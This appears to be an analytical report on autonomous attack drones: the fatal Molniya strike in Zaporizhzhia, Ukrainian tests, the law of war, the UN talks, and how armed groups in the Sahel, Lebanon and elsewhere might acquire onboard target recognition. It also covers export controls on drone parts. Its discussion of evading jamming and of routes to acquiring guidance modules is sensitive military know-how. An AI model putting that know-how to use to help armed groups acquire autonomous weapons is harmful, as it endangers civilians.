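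Euromaidan Press reached the opposite conclusion in the same month after interviewing developers, soldiers and analysts, reporting that weapons able to navigate, detect, select and strike without a pilot "don't exist yet". Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War said that automatic decision-making was still missing. But "Walrus", the National Guard developer, said both armies already had the capability, though they were not using it widely. His colleague "Jack" said such systems were extremely difficult to make reliable at scale.

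Jack and Bondar could both be right, because Bondar's claim requires only a few working drones, while Jack was talking about reliability in large numbers. The disagreement with Stepanenko is harder to resolve. Ukraine had held V2Us without modems for about five months when she said that analysts were not really seeing automatic decisions. She may not have known about them, or she may have reasonably judged that a missing modem is poor evidence of how a drone picks its target.

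Bondar's assessment had changed within a year. In March 2025 she told Nover, for *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, that her Ukrainian military contacts considered themselves very far from "real killer robots". They were talking mainly about Ukraine, and the first V2U without a modem turned up several months later.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike

The Molniya is much simpler than the V2U. Russian volunteers first built it in garages from foam and plywood for about $300, and the state then paid for mass production. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of one model in September 2025, more than 70 a day. The mass-produced versions that Bondar described in April 2026 had ordinary terminal guidance, which did not classify targets.

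Another version appeared over Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, where Ukraine says Russia had been testing autonomous drones since May. Ukrainian interceptor drones first brought some down in late June, according to sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026). Soldiers said the drones were hard to detect and that the Russians typically launched up to 10. Zakharchenko (2026) reported on 3 July in *Kremlin Employing AI-Controlled Attack, Recce Drones Over Zaporizhzhia* that Russia had begun deploying them on a mass scale. Launches of up to 10 look more like an extended trial than mass deployment, compared with more than 70 launches a day of the ordinary model.

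Three days later, Molniyas attacked the city in waves. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), a New York Times report based on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and investigators, gives the most detailed account. People had programmed one of the drones to fly to a particular petrol station. It flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted a radio signal. Near the station, it reportedly chose its exact target itself, most likely the propane tanks, which its software had been trained to recognise.

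The drone failed to get round a building near the station, hit a wall and exploded before reaching the tanks. The blast killed Oleksii Svirin, 41, Roman Karpii, 48, and Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student who was running away, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

On this account, people chose to attack a petrol station, and the drone could not steer past a wall on the way. The software did not mistake three people for a target. Shorter retellings leave out these details. OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the drone as independently selecting and striking the station.

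### Who examined the drones and what reporters saw

A Ukrainian forensic team examined wreckage from the fatal strike and from other strikes in the city. Air defence commanders had first suspected autonomy because the drones carried Nvidia computers and no antennas. Officials said one computer had no encryption, so they could view its stored terrain images and read code showing which kinds of targets the drone was trained to attack. All these investigators and officials are on the Ukrainian side of the war.

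Officials showed the reporters part of this evidence, debris from two drones that had not exploded, and the reporters photographed the computer modules inside. Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that the module was a Jetson Orin. This does not establish what software it ran.

The New York Times article does not show wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians, as the independent Russian news site Meduza pointed out. That drone exploded, so the readable code may have come from another drone's computer. Kramer attributes the code to the module "in the Zaporizhzhia attack", while The Insider writes that experts found the modules in other Russian drones. If the code came from an intact drone, the account of the fatal flight depends on both drones having run the same software and target list. That is plausible for drones from the same series of tests, but Russian engineers could have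 changed the settings between launches.

The evidence that nobody was steering is stronger because it does not depend on one wreck. About a week before the deaths, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, described another Molniya with a camera and a computer but no control antenna. Blast damage could explain one missing antenna, but it is unlikely to explain missing antennas on several drones, some of them largely intact. The whole group's radio silence in flight also suggests that nobody was steering.

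It is less clear how much the drone decided on its own. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called it "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects", which implies less autonomy than a machine choosing whom to kill. Training in virtual reality would also explain how Russia could train a drone to recognize propane tanks without much combat footage of them.

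On 1 July, five days before the civilians died, Life.ru, an outlet that receives funding from Russia's digital development ministry, repeated Beskrestnov's description of the new drone and welcomed it as a sign that Russian drones were becoming independent of enemy jamming. The article was about an attack on a Ukrainian military site. It relied on Beskrestnov, so it does not independently confirm his findings.

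### Reasons to remove the link

A drone with no radio link gives a jammer nothing to disrupt, and Bondar counts this among the V2U's main advantages. Removing the link has other benefits. Many drone detectors rely on picking up radio signals, so one that doesn't transmit may arrive without warning. This kind of drone also needs no pilot, which matters because pilots have become prime targets.

AIN and the Molfar Intelligence Institute give a reason for onboard autonomy that has little to do with jamming. To attack a moving target far behind the front, a pilot needs a satellite network such as Starlink or a complex chain of relays. Without either, remote attacks work only against places whose coordinates are known in advance. A drone that finds trucks by itself needs neither. If this is Russia's main motive, Russia would want such drones even if Ukraine stopped jamming.

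The Zaporizhzhia attack did not need target recognition, because a petrol station doesn't move. Stored pictures and a marked spot could have guided the drone, although recognition might have made it more accurate. The attack makes most sense as a test. Local air defence officials describe it that way, and say Russia has tried out these drones on petrol pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres.

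### Ukraine's own tests

Ukraine has tested a similar weapon, a drone that chooses its targets with no radio connection to a pilot, according to Mykhailo Fedorov, whom Zelenskyy had recently dismissed as defence minister. In an interview published on 31 July 2026 (Kramer 2026, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*), Fedorov said Ukraine had tested the drone in strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea but had not mass-produced it. No deaths from these strikes had been reported by late August, according to Meduza.

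Fedorov was in a position to know, and his statement is more credible than an accusation against an enemy because he was describing his own side's weapon. But he had some reason to promote it, since he named it among the technologies he might work on in the private sector. The tests appear to conflict with his former ministry's rule that a human makes the final decision. They could comply only if choosing the area, or the kind of object to attack there, counts as selecting the target.

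An earlier Ukrainian test, reportedly held near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, may have killed people. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (10 June 2026) reported a senior defence industry figure's account of fully autonomous drones set to destroy anything in a given area. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes the drone maker, Kokhanovskyy, as saying that "everything it sees will be killed" and that there was no connection to the drones and no video from them.

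If the drones sent no video, evidence of the deaths must have come from another source, such as a reconnaissance drone or nearby soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the report as unconfirmed. A manufacturer's account of a single test two years earlier is weak evidence that the software worked well, but it casts doubt on the claim that nobody had tried such a weapon in combat before the V2U.

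### What counts as an autonomous weapon in use

*Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, states that armies are now deploying autonomous weapons on the battlefield and gives Ukraine as an example. Tests in combat are enough to support this claim, but they do not show that either army uses such weapons routinely.

The Zaporizhzhia drone is hard to classify. If the Russian operators chose the station and the software only decided which part of it to hit, the drone could count as semi-autonomous under the US directive, even though nobody could contact it. If it would have attacked any propane tank it found on the way, it was an autonomous weapon. The recovered code might show which is true, because it should determine when the drone starts searching for tanks.

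The Chasiv Yar drones clearly count as autonomous if Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, since people set only the area. So do the V2Us if they really left their route to attack something else. The strongest physical evidence therefore comes from a less clear case of a machine choosing its target.

### Target choice by machine in the law of war

No treaty specifically covers autonomous weapons, so the general law of war applies. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that binds both Russia and Ukraine, requires the people who plan and decide on attacks to do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military. They may not attack if they expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, and they must call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected. The treaty does not require a person to select each target.

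People who send a searching drone into an area therefore have to make these judgements in advance for everything the software might attack. This may be possible on a small stretch of the front where only armoured vehicles move and the drone attacks nothing else. It is much harder in a city, or over several hours when refugees might arrive. The Protocol also prohibits bombarding a town by treating several separate military targets in it as one, so a commander cannot avoid the problem by calling the whole town the target. A drone that kills everything it sees would be lawful only where the people who launched it had good reason to expect no civilians and no wounded or surrendering soldiers.

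The duty to call off an attack is the hardest for a drone without a link to meet. A shell can't be recalled either, but it lands soon after firing, while a drone may search for much longer as the scene below changes. Kramer notes that some experts draw the opposite conclusion, arguing that a weapon able to look before it strikes is safer than a shell or an unguided bomb. That depends on how well the weapon recognises the people and objects it must not attack.

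AIN and the Molfar Intelligence Institute argue that large numbers of drones can make up for a 25 percent error rate. An attacker may accept two or three errors from ten cheap drones. Legally, each error could be an attack on civilians, not just a wasted drone.

A human who approves each target is not always an effective safeguard. The same investigation cites research by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute on operators who receive targets from software. These operators may trust the software more than their own judgement, and they have less time to check each suggestion when suggestions arrive faster. A rule that requires only a person's approval could leave most of the decision to the software.

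The most important legal question about the Zaporizhzhia attack is whether its planners could lawfully target the petrol station. A petrol station is a civilian object unless it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. If this one did not meet that test, attacking it was unlawful, whether a person or the drone picked out the tanks. If it did, the planners still had to consider the people nearby and the chance that an experimental drone would hit something else. They remain responsible for choosing the target and for weighing those risks. Responsibility would be harder to assign if a drone left its planned route and attacked a crowd nobody expected it to find.

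### The UN talks up to November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*, an expert group's task in 2026 was to formulate elements of an agreement without deciding in advance whether it would be binding.

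The group agreed on a text in September (*UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, The Express Tribune). Campaigners accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it. Support for negotiations had been growing. The year before, 42 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft (Stop Killer Robots, 2025).

The member states met in Geneva in November to decide whether to start treaty negotiations. On 21 November they failed to agree, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Instead, they gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. They will decide after it is drafted whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

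Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. Most participating governments thought the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported one or were open to negotiating one. JURIST attributes the push's failure to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, while Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, attributes it to Russia.

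Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules and repeated its call to preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. The decision creates no new obligation for either army in Ukraine. A protocol would bind only the states that accept it, and Russia could also block its adoption under the consensus rule.

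## What incident records show in other conflicts and among armed groups

Russia and Ukraine are industrial states that jam each other's drones heavily. Many other forces that fly cheap attack drones have no industry behind them, and some face enemies who hardly jam at all. If jamming pushes drones toward onboard autonomy, groups under heavy jamming should adopt it first, while the rest keep flying by hand. Records from the Sahel, where jamming is not heavy, show armed groups still flying by hand, as this predicts. Hezbollah, the armed movement that fights Israel from Lebanon, faces heavy jamming but has turned to drones controlled through a cable, which does not fit the prediction.

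### What a count of attacks leaves out

ACLED, a research organisation that records political violence, found that 469 armed groups had used drones in attacks at least once in the five years to 2025. They included insurgents, militias, gangs and cartels, and in 2025 they operated drones in at least 17 countries, among them Myanmar, Mexico, Colombia and Syria. Of the 469 groups, 58 first attacked with drones in 2025. If all 469 had started within the five years, the average would be about 94 new groups a year, so the arrival of new groups may be slowing, although some probably started earlier.

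Drone attacks by non-state groups are concentrated in far fewer places than the groups themselves. More than 90 percent happen in the Middle East and North Africa, according to Horsey, Ellis and colleagues (2025) in *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones*.

Counts also differ by source. In Colombia, ACLED recorded 38 drone attacks in 2024 and 149 in 2025, as The Guardian reported. The defence ministry counted 61 and 333. The increase was about fourfold in ACLED's count and more than fivefold in the ministry's.

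None of these figures shows how a drone found its target. A database entry for a drone strike on a truck looks the same whether a pilot or software steered the drone. Telling the two apart takes wreckage and flight evidence like that collected by investigators in Ukraine, and few other conflicts have anyone who routinely collects it.

### The Sahel, where hardly anyone jams

A much more detailed record covers the Sahel (the dry belt south of the Sahara) and the neighbouring Lake Chad basin. Lyammouri and Milnes (2026), in *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel*, analysed 245 drone incidents involving armed groups in seven countries between September 2023 and early July 2026. Four groups fly armed drones there: JNIM, which is al-Qaeda's affiliate in the region; two branches of Islamic State; and the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a Tuareg separatist movement in northern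 Mali.

Dedicated counter-drone defences (jammers, interceptors or missiles) engaged the attackers in ten of the 245 incidents, and reports mention jamming in only one. Jamming may be more common than this suggests, because a drone that a jammer brings down far from its target may never enter the record. Still, armed groups in the Sahel have had little reason to worry about losing their radio links to jamming.

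JNIM has acted as expected under those conditions. The Guardian's *Jihadist violence in Nigeria and DRC rose sharply last year* (2026) attributes more than 100 cases of drone violence in three years to the group. Lyammouri and Milnes found that it mostly drops explosives from reusable drones and had shown no new capability for over a year. Islamic State's West Africa branch appears in far fewer incidents. The Guardian reports 16 since 2014, including ten attacks, with the rest surveillance.

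The FLA conducts fewer strikes than JNIM but with better equipment, including FPV drones. On 7 April 2026 it attacked an army position near Aguelhok in northern Mali, where the defenders reportedly had a jammer. Two drones reached the target and one of them exploded. Lyammouri and Milnes think the group probably used fibre-optic drones, which it had possessed since July 2025, but they infer this from the drones getting through. A jammer that was switched off or covered the wrong frequencies would explain the attack's success equally well, and so would onboard guidance, although nobody has reported finding any.

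The FLA had fibre-optic drones nine months before the only reported use of jamming against an armed group in the region, which doesn't fit easily with a simple account in which groups adopt such drones in response to jamming. The FLA may have met jammers earlier without anyone reporting it. It may instead have wanted the cable for its better picture and its reach behind hills, or acquired the drones simply because they were fashionable and it could get them. Either of these motives would mean that a group can adopt a jam-proof drone before jamming forces it to, and the same could happen with guidance modules.

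In the FLA's published videos, operators hit a target and then adjust "the lock" to strike again as the target moves. Lyammouri and Milnes treat these attacks as evidence of the operators' skill, which implies that people were doing the aiming. The attacks could be mistaken for autonomous ones because "lock" elsewhere often refers to software that follows an object in the picture.

The other is the "swarm" of about 25 drones that the FLA sent against a military camp at Gao in March 2026. Eighteen pilots reportedly flew them. Lyammouri and Milnes point out that the attack does not meet NATO's or the US Department of Homeland Security's definition of a swarm, since both require autonomous aircraft that communicate with one another in flight. A Russian missile system at the camp reportedly shot down 12 of the drones. Missiles work equally well against drones with or without a radio link, so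 this defence gives attackers no reason to replace pilots with onboard autonomy.

The lack of any confirmed target recognition in 245 incidents is limited evidence that it wasn't used, because the study draws on public reporting, which rarely includes an examination of the wreckage. If investigators had examined the drones from every incident and found no target recognition software, the true share of attacks using it would be below about 1.2 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. If they had examined drones from only 20 incidents, the same result would be compatible with a share of up to 14 percent. Even so, hand-flown drones explain the recorded incidents well, and none requires another explanation.

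Lyammouri and Milnes also used a simulation to estimate how attackers would respond if Sahelian armies bought good defences. In the simulation, a site with radar, jammers and interceptors stopped 81 to 95 percent of most kinds of attack, but only 51 percent of attacks with fibre-optic drones. They therefore expect attackers to shift to fibre-optic drones, and estimate that JNIM and the Islamic State branches could acquire them within four to twelve months once better defences made the change worthwhile. They also foresee larger attacks, more scouting and more skilled pilots, but not onboard recognition.

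That omission should carry little weight, because the simulation includes only six tactics already seen in the region. Recognition software is not one of them, so the simulation could not have shown any advantage from it. The stopping rates are also model outputs based on assumptions, and no Sahelian army has faced enough fibre-optic drones to measure them.

### Lebanon, where the answer was a cable

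Israel is a far more capable opponent than the armies of the Sahel, so Lebanon is a better test of what an armed group does when its radio links are at risk. Stracquadanio (2026) reported in *Frustrating Israel, fiber-optic killer drone technology has arrived in southern Lebanon* that fibre-optic drones had reached the area by June 2026. According to Arab News' *How fiber-optic drones are changing the face of modern warfare* (2026), Hezbollah's growing use of these drones, which are cheap, hard to detect and immune to jamming, has exposed a dangerous gap in Israel's defences.

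This resembles what happened in 2024 and 2025, when the Russian and Ukrainian armies bought cable before guidance software worked well. Hezbollah, which had money, experience and a state sponsor, still chose cable a year or more later. By then cheap guidance modules were on sale in Ukraine and in regular combat use. Hezbollah may have been unable to get good modules, or it may have judged that cable was enough over the short distances of southern Lebanon. Better access to modules would make a difference only in the first case.

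Jamming is only one possible reason for Hezbollah's choice, since radio silence also helps hide the drone and its pilot. A count of the radio-controlled drones Hezbollah lost to jamming before the change would help separate these motives.

News reports can make drones sound autonomous without giving any evidence that they are. *Israel’s military and tech industry race to counter Hezbollah’s latest threat* (Diamond, June 2026) describes small drones cruising undetected over southern Lebanon and northern Israel in search of targets. That description fits a drone flown by a pilot watching a video feed at least as well as an autonomous one. Domani's *Con un joystick è cambiata la guerra di Hezbollah* ("With a joystick, Hezbollah's war has changed") credits the fibre-optic drones with making the difference, and the joystick in its title strongly suggests that people fly them by hand.

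By November, Israel was reinforcing its positions with radars and protective nets against possible attacks by dozens or even hundreds of drones, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israel Fortifies Defenses Against ‘Swarms of Hezbollah Drones’* (2026). Commentators disagreed about whether this reflected real alarm or preparation for an Israeli offensive. Nets stop a drone however it is steered, so if defenders come to rely on them more than on jammers, attackers will gain less from replacing a control cable with onboard software.

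### Sudan, Colombia and the wars at sea

Drone attacks killed at least 2,670 people in Sudan's civil war in 2025, according to ACLED figures in The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026). Deaths rose by 600 percent in a year and attacks by 81 percent, so the average attack killed nearly four times as many people as the year before. Better guidance could explain that change, but so could larger drones, heavier explosives or attacks on more crowded places. The death toll alone is therefore not enough to determine what steered the drones.

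Sudan would nevertheless be a sensible place to look for onboard recognition, because both sides have foreign suppliers. ACLED names Turkey, Russia, Iran and Egypt as sources of the army's drone technology, and networks linked to the United Arab Emirates as the source for the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group fighting the army. Russia has already used cheap drones with target recognition in Ukraine. A well-documented drone wreck from Sudan would be better evidence of onboard recognition there than more casualty figures.

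In Colombia, drone attacks spread from 12 municipalities in 2024 to 41 in 2025, mostly against police, army patrols and rival groups. Armed groups can therefore expand their drone use greatly with no confirmed help from onboard AI. The same is probably true in Myanmar, where opposition forces are among the few non-state groups that Lyammouri and Milnes credit with coordinated attacks on the scale of Gao. In Mexico, ACLED's count covers armed groups' use of drones but not how much jamming they face. Evidence from these three countries does not yet show whether jamming drives autonomy.

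The Houthis, the movement that controls much of Yemen, have attacked ships in the Red Sea, but a hit on a moving ship doesn't prove that the drone recognised it. A long-range drone that flies to fixed coordinates will usually miss, because the ship moves while the drone is on its way. However, a pilot could have corrected the course over a long-range link, or a simpler sensor could have found a large metal object on open water. The 2026 fighting involving Iran is also weak evidence about armed groups, because Iran is a state with its own weapons industry. It is relevant mainly because what Iran fields may later reach the groups it supplies.

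### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim about autonomous drones outside Ukraine comes from the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021). It reported that in 2020, forces of the UN-backed government in Tripoli drove back the army of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander, and that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" then hunted down his retreating troops and supply convoys. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives into its target. The Panel wrote that the autonomous weapons had been programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator, and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

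The Panel's account describes what the weapons could do, but not a particular attack in which a Kargu-2 chose its target. It therefore does not establish that machines hunted people on their own, which news outlets around the world reported might have happened for the first time. The word "or" also leaves unclear which of several weapons struck the convoys, and the annex on the Kargu-2 is a single infographic.

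*Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case by Rešlová on the Red Cross's website, reprints an analysis by James Vincent of The Verge that makes much the same criticism. Vincent found no clear statement that anyone had died in an autonomous attack. He took the Panel's phrase "significant casualties" to refer to Haftar's forces, but in the Panel's text it follows a mention of Haftar's Pantsir air defence systems and appears to refer to those.

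The date is uncertain too. The government's offensive began in late March 2020, and retellings often place the Kargu-2 attack in that month. The Panel's list of embargo violations gives 27 May as the date it identified the Kargu-2 transfer. The drone may have been in use earlier, but the Panel gives no date for an attack.

Experts disagreed about how much to infer. Zachary Kallenborn, a drone specialist, thought the Panel "heavily implies" that the weapons had used machine learning to find targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London replied that the Kargu-2 could operate autonomously but that nobody necessarily knew whether it had. Kallenborn said this is hard to settle because a Kargu-2 looks the same in flight whether a person or software controls it. Its maker, STM, denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous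 strike capability*. STM had also advertised the drone's machine-learning software for use against vehicles and people. Both statements could be true if an operator had to approve each attack.

Libya is also a poor fit for the theory that jamming pushes drones toward autonomy. According to a confidential source of the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, a Turkish electronic warfare system jammed Haftar's drones, so the side with the supposedly autonomous weapons was the one doing the jamming. This might have disrupted that side's own radio links, as often happens in Ukraine, but the Panel does not make that connection.

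An older kind of autonomy may also have been present. The Panel lists the Harpy, an Israeli weapon dating from the 1980s, among those transferred to the Tripoli government's side. The Harpy can circle for hours and dive onto any air defence radar it detects, without an operator choosing the target. It needs no vision model because it homes in on the radar's signal.

### Five ways autonomy could reach armed groups

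An armed group could obtain onboard recognition from a state, buy finished modules, capture them, learn from fighters who return from another war, or develop its own. Evidence that drones have spread in one of these ways is not evidence that recognition software has:

| Route | Drones or drone skills | Onboard recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Supply by a state | Observed in Sudan and Libya | Alleged in Libya, for a government's forces |
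| Purchase of finished products | Observed for commercial drones | No confirmed case |
| Capture | Observed, in small numbers | No confirmed case |
| Returning fighters | Transfer of knowledge reported | No confirmed case |
| Independent development | Reported for Hezbollah's fibre-optic drones | No confirmed case |

A state is the most likely source of advanced systems for an armed group. It can provide tested software, training and replacements when the enemy adapts, so the group would not need a programmer or a collection of labelled images. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point observes that state-supported groups, notably Hezbollah and Hamas, pioneered the use of drones by violent extremists. But a state might hold back its best software, because a captured drone would reveal it to the enemy and might be traced back to the state.

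Armed groups often buy their aircraft. The FLA, for instance, has flown a Chinese-made surveillance drone modified for attack. Guidance modules are less common products than camera drones, and most of their known makers sell to armies at war. That may change, since CSIS describes Ukrainian modules as self-contained units that manufacturers can fit to many types of aircraft, and such a unit is far easier to pass on than the skill of building it.

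Armed groups have so far gained little from capturing government drone equipment. JNIM's published lists of captured equipment usually include no government drones or just one per raid, apparently because Sahelian armies fly few small drones at their outposts. In the region's most striking capture, in April 2026, the FLA and JNIM seized parts of the town of Kidal and temporarily held an intact control station for the Bayraktar TB2, a large Turkish drone. A control station is of little use without the aircraft and a trained crew, and the TB2 is remotely piloted anyway.

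Companies in Ukraine encrypt their drones' onboard software to protect it after capture. CSIS found that an enemy can copy a drone's hardware within weeks but needs much longer to reproduce encrypted software. Ukrainian officials said at least one of the Russian computers recovered in Zaporizhzhia had no encryption. Encryption therefore slows the spread of this technology through captured drones only where manufacturers use it, and it is better at preventing software from being copied than at preventing a working module from being reused.

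Knowledge spreads more easily than equipment. Finabel (2026), an organisation of European land forces, describes how drone know-how passed along a chain from groups in the Middle East to JNIM and Islamic State's West Africa branch. People may have brought it, or it may have come through videos, online contacts or instructors, and it is hard to tell which afterwards. A veteran who has flown guided drones in Ukraine would return home knowing how to use them, but most pilots have never built the software.

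The evidence for independent development is about fibre-optic drones. Ali Jazini, an analyst close to Hezbollah, told Domani that the group makes its fibre-optic drones locally and that they cost only $300. He has an obvious interest in making the weapon sound cheap and self-sufficient, and "locally" could mean assembling imported parts. But the claim is plausible because small workshops in Ukraine also build fibre-optic drones, which are simple to make. Adding target recognition would be harder, because a workshop would also have to collect images, test the software in flight and retrain it when it fails.

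### Why adoption could be fast

The Combating Terrorism Center compares extremists' adoption of drones to a pattern in evolution in which long quiet periods alternate with short bursts of change. If that is right, the near absence of onboard guidance among armed groups today is a poor predictor of the next few years. The spread of drones in the Sahel supports this view. Lyammouri and Milnes report that as groups learned from one another, the delay before a second group adopted the same capability shrank to as little as two months.

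Onboard guidance would also solve armed groups' shortage of good pilots, a problem they have even without jamming. Lyammouri and Milnes estimate, from Ukrainian training data, that the 18 pilots at Gao used up about 180 practice drones and needed about 8,600 hours of training in total. That is nearly 480 hours each, or twelve weeks of full-time work. According to CSIS, a Ukrainian soldier can learn to operate a guided drone in a day or less. Flying in a coordinated attack is much harder, but the difference suggests how much training a group could save on simple attacks.

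The shortage of drones strengthens this argument. Lyammouri and Milnes think a lack of inventory, more than a lack of ability, keeps these groups from carrying out more damaging attacks. A guidance module that doubled the hit rate would have roughly the same effect as doubling the number of drones, and cost far less. Poor groups might therefore gain more from guidance than rich armies do, if they could get working modules.

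Armed groups can easily buy consumer drones, but this does not show that they can obtain drones with onboard autonomy, and it is easy to overstate how close they are to doing so. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, discusses consumer drones alongside Russia's Rusak-S, which has AI and autonomous terminal guidance but comes from a state's war industry.

### Why it could be slow

Dass (2026), in *Understanding Terrorist Innovation*, attributes terrorist groups' adoption of drones to a combination of factors inside the group and enablers outside it. Cheap modules and public software are outside enablers. Someone inside the group must also want the tool enough to commit scarce people and money to it, and many groups have little reason to.

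Radio control works in the Sahel, and in 69 percent of the incidents that Lyammouri and Milnes analysed, the target was a fixed installation such as a base or a militia camp. Terminal guidance helps most when the target is a moving vehicle or the radio link fails, and most of these attacks involved neither. JNIM would benefit even less because it prefers drones that return, and terminal guidance steers a drone into its target.

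Where jamming does become a problem, controlling a drone by cable is easier than adding onboard autonomy, because a group that can already fly an FPV drone needs little new knowledge to fly one on a cable. But a group that wanted to strike moving vehicles 100 km away could not do it by cable, so it would have fewer alternatives to autonomy software.

Simple guidance also does not replace everything that armed groups value in a pilot. The FLA's strikes in late 2025 hit the particular buildings that housed the controls for Mali's Turkish drones, and a drone that attacks the first object of the right type would have been much less useful. Armed groups also publish video of their attacks to win recruits and embarrass governments. A drone that flies on without a link cannot send back video of the hit, so another drone would have to film it.

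Data and testing are further obstacles, mainly for target recognition. A group could use software that only follows a patch of the image without collecting any labelled pictures of targets. Public photo collections contain cars, trucks and people, which are much of what an armed group in the Sahel would meet, but public models perform poorly on images taken from the air. Every flight test also risks losing a drone from a small stock.

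The arguments for delay are therefore much stronger for drones that select their own targets than for terminal guidance. Among armed groups with a state sponsor and an enemy that jams, terminal guidance could appear within a year or two, perhaps first on drones that fly too far for a fibre-optic cable. In the Sahel, the pace probably depends on what the defenders buy. Lyammouri and Milnes recommend installing defences that include jamming at bases, mines and pipelines. If the armies follow that advice, they expect the groups to respond with cable, which would repeat the first step of the Ukrainian sequence. If the groups go straight to software instead, the case that jamming causes autonomy will be considerably stronger than it is now.

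### Attackers who do not care whom they hit

An attacker willing to kill anyone would not need software that can tell a soldier from a farmer or a military truck from a bus. That attacker could skip some of the work that now delays armies, and publicly available software would be closer to sufficient.

Indifference to victims makes onboard autonomy only somewhat easier for an armed group, because the model must still find small objects from the air. A lower detection threshold would catch more of them but would also send drones into shadows, rocks and empty vehicles. A group with a few dozen drones would lose many of them this way, and it does care about wasting weapons.

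Drones that attacked any person they saw could also kill the group's own men, who often wear no uniform that a camera could recognise. Lyammouri and Milnes found 23 attacks that combined drones with a ground assault, most often by about 50 fighters. Where several armed groups share an area, the drones could hit allies too. Groups that depend on local people for shelter and recruits have a further reason for restraint, even if they ignore the law.

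The danger is greatest with attackers who have no troops nearby and no local support to lose. Removing the pilot would mainly let them attack on a larger scale, since one person could launch more drones than he could fly. It would also make it harder for investigators to establish who chose the victims. But attackers who want to kill indiscriminately already have bombs and mortars, which do not depend on recognition software. Such software would add most for attackers who want to hit a particular kind of target but tolerate many mistakes. More armed groups fit that description than are wholly indifferent to whom they kill.

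## What recovered parts show about export controls

Almost every computer light and cheap enough to guide a small drone is a civilian product. The United States and its allies have restricted sales of such products to Russia since 2022, yet Ukrainian investigators keep finding them in Russian drones. Few buyers face stricter controls than Russia, so these finds are some of the best evidence of how far export controls can slow onboard autonomy.

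### A count of 705 parts

Ukraine's military intelligence service publishes an online catalogue of foreign parts from Russian weapons, called War & Sanctions. In January 2026 it held more than 5,350 electronic components. Bondar used it to work out where the hardware for Russia's onboard AI comes from. She kept only parts from unmanned aircraft, and of those only processors, which run the software, memory, which holds the model and the images it is working on, and sensors, which supply the images and measurements. That left 705 parts:

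| Type of part | Parts | Share from US firms | Approximate number from US firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 465 | 57% | 264 |
| Memory | 122 | 69% | 84 |
| Sensors | 118 | 38% | 45 |
| Total | 705 | 56% | 393 |

Chinese firms made less than 9 percent of the 705, or at most 63 parts. They did best in sensors, with about 16 percent.

Bondar's count is broad because it includes every processor that could in theory support AI. Swiss firms account for more than a fifth of the processors. Most of those probably come from STMicroelectronics, which is based near Geneva and makes small control chips that keep many hobby drones level. These chips are far too weak to run a vision model on live video. The sensors include accelerometers and gyroscopes, which any self-stabilising drone needs. The count is therefore a better guide to what Russian drones are made of than to how many can recognise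 a target. Bondar writes that the parts alone do not confirm autonomy.

### What the count cannot show

A catalogue of parts does not measure how many Russia uses. Dovhaniuk reports in *A microcomputer was discovered in the new Russian Monochrome missile* that the drones and missiles Russia launched on the night of 2 July contained 35,000 foreign components, more than six times the number of entries in the whole catalogue. One entry can represent a chip that Russia buys by the thousand or a chip from one prototype. The shares also depend on which wrecks investigators open and which parts still have readable markings.

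Bondar assigns each part to the country where its maker is headquartered, which may not be where the part was made. In *Jetson Orin Nano 8GB Country of Origin*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a customer asks how to tell Chinese-made modules from American ones, because the product information lists both countries. The V2U, the Russian drone that flew without a modem, shows how country labels can mislead. Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone* reports that its computer is the Leetop A203, a Chinese product built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin. Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U's foreign parts as mainly Chinese. This is consistent with Bondar's low figure for China, because the description covers all the foreign parts of one drone, while Bondar counted three kinds of part across many drones.

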